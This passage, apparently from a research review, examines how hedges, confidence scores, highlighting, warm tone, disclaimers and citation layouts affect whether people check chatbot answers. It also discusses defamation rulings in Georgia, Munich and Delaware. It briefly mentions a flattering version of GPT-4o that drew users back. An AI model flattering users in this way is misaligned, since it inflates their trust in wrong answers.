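Steyvers and colleagues measured how well language models' probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination, was 0.75 for two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, on multiple-choice questions, and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o on trivia. The researchers then showed people the answers with the models' usual explanations, but without the probabilities, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The AUC for the participants' estimates was only about 0.6, so the explanations conveyed little of the information in the probabilities.

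In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations. They began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5), some were short (a median of 34), and others gave only the answer and the statement of confidence.

People trusted the answers more when the wording was more certain or the explanation was longer, but the longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. A chatbot that adds a long explanation after a hedge may therefore undo some of the hedge's effect.

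The researchers next simulated a product that matches its wording to its probabilities. They kept only the ratings where the two happened to match, such as when an answer with a low probability came with "I am not sure." People's confidence in these answers was better calibrated than with the usual explanations, and it better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. People who used such a product for weeks might do even better, because they could learn that its hedges reflected its probabilities.

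But the matched wording didn't help people answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Participants in those experiments gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they gave a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Few of them had the expertise to find a better answer, and they had only the model's response to work from, so knowing that an answer was doubtful was of little use to them.

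### Hedges placed at random

Hedges improved people's answers in an experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024). In September 2023, 404 American adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked.

Of the 404 people, 114 had no access to AI. The others saw responses from a fictional search engine, which were adapted from Microsoft Copilot's answers and were right half the time. In two of the groups, half the responses opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

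| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges clearly lowered users' agreement with the model and raised users' accuracy. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues conclude that the wording of a hedge matters, although the two kinds didn't differ clearly on either measure.

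First-person and impersonal hedges did differ in how they affected the system's reputation. People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system (an average of 2.91 out of 5) than people who saw impersonal hedges (3.36) or none (3.25). They were also more likely to attribute the doubt to the system's limitations (20.7% against 7.4%), while people who saw impersonal hedges more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. A company that wanted to admit doubt without losing users would therefore have some reason to choose the impersonal wording, even though it may do less to prevent errors.

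The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they gave no information about whether a response was right. They seem to have helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged responses and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The group without AI did well, which suggests that searching usually worked. In the example of 100 answers, random hedging is like advising people to check 20 answers chosen at random, which still finds 4 errors.

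First-person hedges on some responses may have made people more careful in general, rather than making the unhedged responses seem safe. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, 43.6% of participants' answers were right in the first-person group, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. With impersonal hedges, the figure was 32.8%, about the same as with no hedges. Both comparisons come from an exploratory analysis. They are also weak evidence about a product whose hedges are usually justified, because its users would have a better reason to trust unhedged responses.

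In the pilot study *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people quiz questions with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers began with "I'm not sure", and the attached source either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. Participants opened the source for 70% of the hedged answers and 30% of the others. After opening it, they accepted 58% of answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

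Sohn and colleagues also report that hedges had more effect when the citation didn't match. With matching citations, a hedge cut the number of answers accepted from 38 to 34 out of 60. With unrelated citations, it cut the number from 36 to 30. These reductions differ by only two answers, which could easily be chance. The increase in checking is much larger, but it comes from only six people, who had a "View Source" button and weren't allowed to search elsewhere. Half of the answers with unrelated citations were right, so rejecting them wasn't always an improvement.

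### Highlighted numbers and highlighted words

Unlike a hedge, which casts doubt on a whole answer, highlighting can show the reader which part to check. In a Microsoft study, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested both users' failure to check answers and highlighting as a remedy. Participants imagined that they ran a delivery service and tried to pick the SUV in each pair with more cargo space relative to its length.

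In the first experiment, 90 people used either an ordinary search engine or a search tool built on GPT-3.5. Those with the AI tool took about half as long on each task and rated their experience 4.41 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for those with the search engine. But on a final task where the tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for a Toyota 4Runner, 47% of its users chose the right vehicle, compared with 93% of those with the search engine. The AI tool's users still rated their results as just as reliable as the search engine's users did.

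In the second experiment, 120 people used an AI tool built on GPT-3, which let the researchers see the token probabilities. One group saw plain text. Another saw a red background behind measurements with a probability of 50% or less, and a third group also saw green behind the rest. On the hard task, 26% of the first group chose the right vehicle, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours.

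The highlighting worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among those who had started by asking for a direct comparison of the two vehicles, 15 of 31 people who saw highlighting asked a useful follow-up question on the hard task. On the easier task before it, where the answers were mostly right, 5 of 24 did. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 people followed up on either task. People who saw highlighting rated the tool slightly lower for reliability and overall experience, but the differences could be due to chance.

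Spatharioti and colleagues tested highlighting under unusually favourable conditions. They gave GPT-3 the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard task, so the red marks usually fell on real errors and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. Outside the experiment, a second query might repeat the error. The result shows the effect of accurate highlighting when checking again is quick and reliable. In Li and Aral's experiment, where people had no links to follow, orange marks lowered trust without making people examine the answers more closely.

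Villavicencio and colleagues tested less carefully controlled cues, of the kind a company could add to a chatbot today. They gave 192 American adults, nearly all with degrees, eight hard medical questions along with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search Google during the task. One group saw no uncertainty cue. Each of the other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words.

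None of the cues clearly changed the share of questions people got right, which ranged from 61.7% with the single score to 65.7% with no cue. Word shading raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was about 6 points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the shading made people trust the answers more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people about the parts of an answer that weren't red.

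People who saw the diagram clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no cue, and they also searched less. The researchers suggest that people treated studying the diagram as a substitute for looking at outside evidence. But they didn't agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their own answers.

The two experiments coloured different things. In the choice between SUVs, the colours marked the numbers that decided the question, and were mostly accurate. In the medical answers, any word could turn red, and an unusual word can have a low probability even in a true sentence. Some participants said the red words showed them where to look, while others called them "visual noise". The researchers also left the estimates uncalibrated because they wanted to test what current models produce, so the null result doesn't rule out that better cues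 might work.

Highlighting can also make people too cautious. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found that highlighting uncertain words reduced overreliance on difficult questions but slowed people down. According to Warren and colleagues, it also made them more likely to reject correct answers.

### What people think "85% confident" means

Even an accurate confidence score can mislead people who misunderstand it. In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a chatbot that gave its confidence as a label, a percentage or a phrase. All eight wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence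 meant the system had already checked. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

These readings lead to different behaviour. If "85% confident" means a 15% chance of error, the woman with the recycling should look up the closing time. If it means that the chatbot has already verified the answer, she has no reason to. Most of the interviewees still preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact. They could forgive a chatbot for having low confidence in a right answer, but not for having high confidence in a wrong one. One said that if this happened, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

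In the researchers' May 2025 survey of 1,000 chatbot users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about a health question, compared with 77% for legal matters and 59% for everyday needs such as recipes. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of verifying an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources. Nearly 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time but not always, which could still mean checking very few.

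In the experiment that followed in June 2025, each of the 5,151 participants studied one screenshot of a chatbot's answer for at least 30 seconds. The answer, which was either right or wrong, explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a simple physics problem or gave the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of the correct 100 mg.

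Some participants saw no cue and some saw only source icons. The rest saw high or low confidence, shown as a small label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a phrase with source icons. The researchers showed high confidence on some wrong answers and low confidence on some right ones, so the cue did not indicate whether an answer was correct.

People who saw high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those who saw low confidence rated it at 3.62. Average ratings were also 3.77 for right answers and 3.62 for wrong ones. The confidence cue, which was uninformative, therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and both effects were small. Differences between the kinds of cue were also small, and people who saw a cue often did not differ in trust or perceived accuracy from people who saw none.

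When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, trust rose by an average of 0.45 points for right answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones. The kind of cue then largely stopped mattering, which isn't a failure of the cues, because they are meant to help people before they know whether an answer is right. However, trust fell further when a wrong answer had come with high confidence. Companies therefore have a reason not to overstate their chatbots' confidence, but that reason is weaker if users don't notice the mistakes.

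Participants were more sceptical of the medical answers whichever cue they saw, so they rated both right and wrong answers lower. There was no clear sign that this helped them tell the two apart. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence cues also worked less well on medical questions, but they found no significant difference between topics in how high and low confidence affected perceived accuracy.

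Four of the six researchers list Meta, which has its own chatbot, as an affiliation, and one of them also lists OpenAI. The European Union and a Danish research centre helped fund the work. The affiliations aren't a reason to reject the figures. However, the experiment measured things that would interest a company, such as whether people would use the chatbot and recommend it, and didn't measure whether anyone would act on a wrong answer.

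### When a hedge is worth showing

Making an answer look doubtful and helping people judge it are different effects. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured both with 210 people. They read exchanges in which a "Helper" told a "Worker" where to place the pieces of a puzzle, and they rated from 0 to 100 how confident the Worker seemed and how likely it was to have placed a piece correctly. The last column shows how much higher they rated correct placements than wrong ones:

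| Worker's messages | Apparent confidence | Perceived correctness | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 85.5 | 77.6 | −0.1 |
| More detailed | 85.7 | 67.3 | 16.8 |
| Hedged | 58.5 | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| "Self-hedged" | 56.6 | 61.5 | 8.8 |

The two hedged versions made the Worker seem about equally unsure, but people discriminated much better with one than the other. The self-hedged version was an exploratory addition with only 42 participants, so the size of the gap is uncertain. More detailed messages also helped people judge the placements, without making the Worker seem less confident.

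A hedge that doesn't discriminate can still help if it makes people check, as Kim and colleagues found, but it also makes them reject some right answers. In their exploratory analysis, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong, a gain of 8.4 points. When the AI was right, it lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 points. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the hedge therefore helps when

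**8.4(1 − p) > 3.0p, or p < 8.4 / 11.4 ≈ 74%.**

Impersonal hedges produced a gain of 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and a loss of 11.7 points when it was right, so adding them at random helps overall if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. The AI in the experiment was right half the time, so even random hedges were worthwhile.

The chatbot in the example of 100 answers is right 80% of the time. Based on these figures, hedging every answer would probably lower people's accuracy by 0.7 points with first-person hedges and 6.3 with impersonal ones. Hedging only the flagged answers, which are 40% likely to be right, would help with either wording, but hedging the unflagged answers, which are 90% likely to be right, would do more harm than good. The thresholds are rough and come from medical questions that people could research. They would probably change if users learned from experience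 that a chatbot's hedges were usually justified.

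## Conversational tone and the placing of warnings

A hedge on a doubtful answer gives the user a reason to check that answer in particular. A chatbot's tone and standing warnings are usually the same for every answer, so they can't show which answers are likely to be wrong. They can still change how suspicious the user is in general, and a small change may be enough to affect whether she checks. The woman in the recycling example checks if she thinks the chance of an error is above 6.7%. If a cheerful tone lowered her estimate from 8% to 5%, she would not look up the closing time.

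### A friendlier wrong answer

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) told 477 people online that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and got a false answer, in either a more or a less conversational style. Some of the answers were absurd, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

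Liao and Sundar explain the effect through the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. In their account, a conversational assistant keeps this rule from coming to mind. The link to believing a claim about ginger is indirect, since a machine without feelings could still be right about medicine. In an earlier conference version of the same experiment, Liao and Sundar instead proposed that conversation creates a sense of another person's presence. Both explanations could be correct. The researchers randomly assigned the tone but not the participants' beliefs, so the effect of tone is better established than either explanation.

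The researchers also varied whether people were warned about the answer or could check it. One group had neither a warning nor a way to check, and another saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. A third group had an optional button that checked whether evidence backed the answer, and a fourth had to click such a button before going on. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that nearly half of the people given the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and the icon alone did not lower it.

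People who choose to click may already have doubts, as in the experiments on citations, and those doubts may explain part of the drop in trust in the optional group. The required check is a fairer test because everyone in that group had to click. All the answers were false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. Testing whether the buttons helped people tell true answers from false ones would require an experiment with some of each.

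A warm tone might also lead people to check answers less. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, May 2026) reports an experiment in which 199 people each answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was right about three of them. The questions concerned facts on which sources conflict, such as which South American country has the most diverse plant life after Brazil. The correct answer is Colombia, but some sources give Venezuela. The warm version of the chatbot gave the same content as the neutral version, but it opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Participants could use any source they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

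A warm tone had no clear effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers or on how many questions they got right. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that people chose its answer were about twice as high with the warm version as with the neutral one. Someone with a 50% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 67% chance with the warm one. The margin of error is wide, from almost no effect to odds nearly four times as high.

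The estimate of this effect was almost the same for right answers, with odds 1.9 times as high, as for wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that it was statistically significant only for wrong answers, which makes it sound as if warmth specifically hides errors, but the result for right answers only just missed significance. The simpler reading is that warmth made people somewhat more agreeable whatever the chatbot told them. With a chatbot that was right half the time, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out, which fits the lack of a clear effect on accuracy. Agreeing more often would help with a chatbot that was usually right.

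The experiment may also understate the effect of tone, because it compared a fairly friendly chatbot with an even friendlier one. Participants gave the neutral chatbot an average warmth rating of 4.78, above the middle of the scale, and the warm one 5.66.

If a company compared how often users of these two versions ended up with the right answer, it would see no clear difference. It would then have little reason to give up a tone that might bring users back, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did.

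### People who always check and people who never do

In the same experiment, 82 of the 199 participants opened at least one ordinary web page for all six questions, and 63 never opened one, so nearly three-quarters either always checked on the open web or never did. Participants reached only about 1% of these pages through links in the chatbot's answers, and a button that ran a Google search helped them find others.

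Users were no more likely to check an answer when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They were more likely to open a web page when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot, but that belief led them to reject right answers as well as wrong ones.

Trust in chatbots predicted checking better than anything else the researchers measured, apart from people's unexplained personal habits. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open a web page and somewhat less likely to consult another AI tool. They were more likely to send the same chatbot another message, which is the weakest kind of check.

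Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude that people had before the study. However, they measured it after the six questions, when anyone who had checked might already have found several errors in the chatbot's answers. Checking may therefore have made some people sceptical. The sharp division between people who always checked and people who never did is harder to explain this way, because nobody had seen an error before the first question.

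Participants who felt familiar with a question's topic were not clearly more or less likely to check the chatbot's answer, but they were more inclined to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. As a result, they did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

Opening ordinary web pages was not associated with more correct answers either, partly because the researchers had picked questions for which a quick search turns up misleading pages. People who tended to consult other AI tools did get more answers right, and the researchers suggest using a second AI tool as an alternative way to check answers. But those people had chosen their own methods and may have differed in other ways. Many recruits dropped out when asked to install the extension, so the shares of habitual checkers and non-checkers may not hold for the public.

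If checking is largely a habit that users bring with them, a small change in tone can't do much to start or stop it. A warning is a more direct way to try to reach people who never check.

### A caution after "Show more"

In February 2026, Gregory reported in the Guardian article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the part of an AI Overview users see first carried no warning about health answers. The warning appeared only if users clicked "Show more", below all the additional text and in a smaller, lighter font. According to the Irish Examiner, which reprinted the article, the warning told users to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis and ended with "AI responses may include mistakes."

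Google did not deny any of this. A spokesperson said it was inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek professional advice, because their text often mentions medical attention "when appropriate". Telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance is more useful than small print about mistakes, but it doesn't warn them that the summary itself may be wrong.

The Guardian found errors in Google's AI health summaries, including advice that people with pancreatic cancer avoid high-fat food, which is often the opposite of what doctors recommend. Mathur (2026) reported in January, in *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, that the summaries then stopped appearing for some searches about liver tests, though slightly different wording still produced them at first. Google said its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in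 many cases the information was not inaccurate.

Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the caution to be the first thing people see, in type as large as the rest. The changes reported since then concern other parts of the page. In March, according to The Insider's *Google отключила функцию поиска с использованием ИИ*, Google dropped a separate feature that collected health tips from ordinary people, saying this was to simplify the page, not for safety. In October, *Google AI Overviews Label Missing On Some AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that the "AI Overview" label had disappeared from some desktop results about films and television shows. Schwartz suspected a bug, since the label remained on mobile phones and a similar bug had occurred before.

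### Fewer disclaimers, many referrals

Chatbots can also put a warning in the answer itself. One of the researchers quoted in the Guardian's article, Sonali Sharma, had measured how often they do. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, took 500 medical questions of the kind people type into search engines and put each one to a range of models three times. They ran all the tests in early 2025, on models that companies had released over the previous few years:

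| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Models differed widely, which the averages don't show. The 2022 figure is for a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its answers about mental health and 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines. Most of the 2024 average comes from Gemini 1.5 Flash, at 57.2%. By 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

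Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimers on questions about medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Even if the other three 2025 models gave none, the average across the four would be about 10%. The fall in image disclaimers was therefore probably real but smaller than reported.

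The definition of a disclaimer matters even more. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or can't give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues counted both in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). They sent 227 queries from real patients to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. Grok 3, which had no disclaimers in the first study, explicitly advised people to see a doctor, sometimes urgently, in 89% of its answers. The advice also became more urgent as the symptoms did.

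Reis and colleagues selected queries from people with undiagnosed symptoms who hadn't yet seen anyone about them, so a referral was an obvious reply. A language model rated the answers, and its ratings matched doctors' only moderately on some of them. Even so, the two studies suggest that models largely stopped describing their own limits but kept sending people to doctors. A referral may be more useful than a statement of the model's limits, because the user can act on it to check the answer.

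Disclaimer rates vary widely in later studies. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) found health disclaimers in 82.8% of written answers about low back pain but in only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every written answer and in none about images. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models in Cerebral Palsy* (2026), GPT-4o included a disclaimer in 96.9% of its answers to questions about hip X-rays. The November 2024 version of the same model had given none for mammograms in Sharma and colleagues' tests. No single rate describes a model, because the rate depends so much on the questions and how researchers ask them.

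Sharma and colleagues suggest that developers may put fluent conversation and engagement ahead of disclaimers, but they acknowledge that they can't see the design decisions behind the decline in disclaimers. Among the models they tested on images, the more accurate ones also gave fewer disclaimers. A developer could defend this pattern as reasonable, but less easily if the remaining disclaimers don't appear where the remaining errors are. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* used ten invented cases to test this. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often its answers to a case carried a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful, so the disclaimers would have given users almost no help in recognizing dangerous answers.

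### What a standing notice can change

A notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" stays on the screen whatever the answer, so it could only work by raising the user's general estimate of the error rate. The woman in the recycling example already knows that the chatbot can make mistakes, and she can't learn from the notice how often it does. The notice is more useful to users who don't know that AI tools can invent things, if they read it.

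There is very little direct evidence on whether such notices change behaviour. The warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment is the nearest equivalent, and it did not lower trust in answers that were all false. However, participants encountered a new assistant only once, and the experiment measured how they rated their trust rather than what they did. A notice that users have seen hundreds of times, mostly beside answers that caused them no trouble, may well have even less effect. To find out, a company could hide the notice from a random group of users and compare how often the two groups open sources.

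In some of the experiments described earlier, hedges led people to look things up, even when researchers placed the hedges at random. But those hedges came in the first words of an answer, and only some answers had them. A notice in small type at the edge of the screen lacks both advantages, because it sits outside the answer and is the same for every answer.

### Warnings in court

A warning can be useful to the company that displays it even if it changes nobody's behaviour. In May 2025 a trial court in Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host and campaigner for gun rights, who had sued OpenAI for defamation. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented an allegation that Walters had been involved in embezzlement (Tedone, 2026).

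*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out the court's three independent reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Second, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent or that it had acted with the "actual malice" that American law requires when a public figure sues. Third, Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages, and he couldn't recover other kinds.

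In a Georgia radio host's defamation case against OpenAI, the judge noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl, the user, that it sometimes gives inaccurate information, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). She reasoned that someone who had received those warnings and, like Riehl, had seen ChatGPT invent things would not have believed the claim about the host "without attempting to verify it". She also treated the warnings as part of OpenAI's efforts to prevent harm, which weighed against a finding of malice.

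Riehl was an unusual reader, though, because he sat on the foundation's board, was suspicious of the claim, and knew that ChatGPT's information predated the lawsuit. He established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The court therefore never had to decide what would happen if a reader saw the same warnings, believed the claim anyway and spread it. According to Eric Goldman's blog, lawsuits of this kind are finished if warnings alone can defeat a defamation claim, but this case is too weak to reveal much about future ones.

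A German court took a different view of what readers can be expected to do. Google's autocomplete had been suggesting the German word for "scam" to anyone who typed in a Munich publisher's name. In January 2026, people who ran that search got an AI Overview that linked the publisher to subscription traps and invented phone calls. On 28 May, Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), issued an interim injunction against most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

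Google argued that users could check the linked sources and generally knew not to trust AI output blindly. *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026) reports the court's answer that a publisher isn't usually freed from liability just because readers could disprove a statement by further research. The AI overview was understandable on its own and gave no hint that its content might be unreliable. The court compared it to a newspaper teaser, for which a publisher is liable even if readers never open the article. It added that AI Overviews would lose much of their benefit if people generally regarded them as unreliable.

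A careful reader could have caught the error in this case by checking the linked pages, because none of them connected the publishers with the dubious firms. In general, checking may be harder than Google's argument implies. The Decoder cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that AI Overviews were right 91% of the time but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the right answers. Someone who opened those sources would often find no support for a correct answer and might reasonably reject it.

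Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the court's theory of liability new, though the falsehood was ordinary. German courts had treated search engines as only helping users find other people's statements, but the Munich court held that an overview is Google's own statement. The ruling isn't final, and ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Google will appeal.

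A Delaware Superior Court judge has since let a similar dispute go forward, refusing in July to dismiss Robert Starbuck's claim over what Google's AI had said about him (*Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). Claims Journal (2026) reports that she put off the new legal questions about AI, including one about his allegation that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. He said he had learned this from the chatbot itself. The decision only lets the case continue, so it doesn't settle how much a warning is worth.

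### Protection without a check

Under the Georgia court's reasoning, a warning can protect a company even if it doesn't prompt most users to check. The court asked what a reasonable reader with Riehl's knowledge would have believed, not how many ChatGPT users verify its answers. A notice that nobody acts on doesn't change the share of errors users catch, so if it lowers the company's expected legal costs, it makes guessing slightly more profitable in the earlier calculation. A warning that made people check would expose more errors and probably reduce users' trust in the company somewhat. No evidence shows that OpenAI or Google designed its notices with this in mind, but the incentive exists wherever courts count a warning in a company's favor because it appeared on the screen.

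The placement of a warning matters even under the Georgia court's reasoning. Riehl had received repeated warnings before he read the false claim. Someone who reads the first lines of a health overview and never clicks "Show more" hasn't seen Google's caution, so the company would have a weaker argument that she should have known better.

The Munich ruling leaves open whether a prominent warning beside the claims would have helped Google. ASIS reads it as a finding that a disclaimer was not enough. But The Decoder describes an argument about what users generally know and could look up, and the court objected that the overview itself contained no sign of doubt. Google could add one, but it would then have to convince the court that readers took it seriously and still convince readers that the overview was worth having.

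Warnings also reach only the person who reads the answer. The woman with the recycling can protect herself from a wrong closing time by opening the council's page. The Munich publishers could not protect themselves by checking, because the people who needed to check were their potential customers.

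## Designs that make people check, and why they are disliked

A user can ignore a warning. Researchers have tried two stronger approaches. One puts the evidence beside the answer, so that checking takes less effort. The other withholds the answer until the user has waited or thought about the question.

### Four places to put a source

Jiangen He and Jiqun Liu tested the same four layouts for showing a chatbot's sources in two papers, *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (December 2025) and *Seeing to Think?* (January 2026). In both, Americans questioned a chatbot about a policy, such as universal health care, and wrote a short essay. All four layouts put small source badges in the text. The collapsible layout kept the details of the sources in a closed list. The hover card showed a source's details when the user pointed at its badge. The footer listed every source below the answer, and the sidebar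 placed each source beside the passage that cited it.

The papers appear to report separate data. The December experiment had 394 participants, paid them $3 and included a fifth group that saw no sources. The January experiment had 372 participants, paid them $4 and required them to cite at least four sources in their essays. These are the January averages per person:

| Layout | Times pointing at a source's details | Times opening a source | Time reading sources |
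|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
| Sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

Pointing at a source is weak evidence of attention, because the mouse crosses visible sources on its way to something else. Opening a source is deliberate, and people did it most with the layout that hid the details. They probably had to open a source to find out what it was, whereas a hover card showed them the title, the website and a snippet of text. Fewer openings therefore may not mean less checking. If a snippet from the council's page gave the recycling centre's Saturday hours, the woman in the earlier example could check the closing time in seconds.

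In December, people pointed at sources in much the same pattern but opened fewer than one on average, ranging from 0.32 with hover cards to 0.85 with the collapsible list. The January participants opened more with every layout, perhaps because they had to cite sources. If so, the task affected how many sources people opened at least as much as the layout did.

The December experiment also measured changes in people's knowledge of the topic, as they rated it themselves, and in their opinions. He and Liu report that visible sources reduced knowledge gains at first but that this reversed as the number of citations grew. For the sidebar, compared with no sources, their statistical model gives

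**effect on knowledge = −1.93 + 0.08 × number of citations.**

The effect of −1.93 is for a conversation with no citations, which would be very unusual. The effect reaches zero at about 24 citations, and the January conversations, which used the same underlying chatbot, had about 26. If the December conversations had a similar number, the sidebar made little difference to what a typical participant learned.

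The sidebar was also the only layout that clearly increased people's agreement with claims about their topic, so He and Liu suggest it may make answers more persuasive. But by the same calculation, that effect shrinks from 1.89 to about 0.3 at 26 citations, so the evidence for this is weak.

In January, the layouts didn't clearly differ in how much people trusted the chatbot or how satisfied they were. He and Liu call this a "design safety zone", in which designers can make sources more prominent without annoying anyone. That claim is too strong, because with about 93 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest drop in satisfaction, and people did rate the sidebar as less useful than the collapsible list when answers had few citations. Neither experiment included planted false claims, so neither can show which layout helps people catch them.

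### Matching each claim to its evidence

Even with a source in view, the user has to find the relevant sentence in it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that finds it for questions about scientific papers. A language model splits the answer and the papers into single claims and matches them. The tool shows which claims in the answer have a match. It also lists, in red, relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out, which an ordinary citation can't reveal.

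The researchers tested it with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two 300-word drafts that a language model had written about four papers on Mars missions. For one draft they had PaperTrail, and for the other they had ordinary citations that opened the source passage. The researchers measured reliance by how little people changed:

**reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the longer version).**

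They ignored common words such as "the". A score of 1 means that the person left the draft alone.

Trust in the language model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with ordinary citations, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Reliance hardly differed, at 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it.

A sample of 26 is too small to rule out a moderate change in reliance. The measure also counts edits whether or not the draft needed them, so someone who checked every claim, found them all sound and changed nothing would score the same as someone who never checked. The result therefore doesn't show whether people checked more.

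Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three reasons why trust fell but editing didn't increase. Learning the new screen may have taken attention away from the draft. People may have trusted the whole system more because it showed them the model's faults. Or PaperTrail may have reassured some people and alarmed others, so that the changes in their editing cancelled out. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

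The participants' comments suggest that a simpler reason was lack of time. More than half complained of it, and the instructions suggested spending about 20 minutes on each draft. PaperTrail answered a set of prepared questions instantly but took about 90 seconds to answer a new one. Participants sent it about four messages on average, which could have meant up to six minutes of waiting. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

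They were also unpaid volunteers, and correcting a mistake in the draft took work, while leaving one in would have had no consequences for them.

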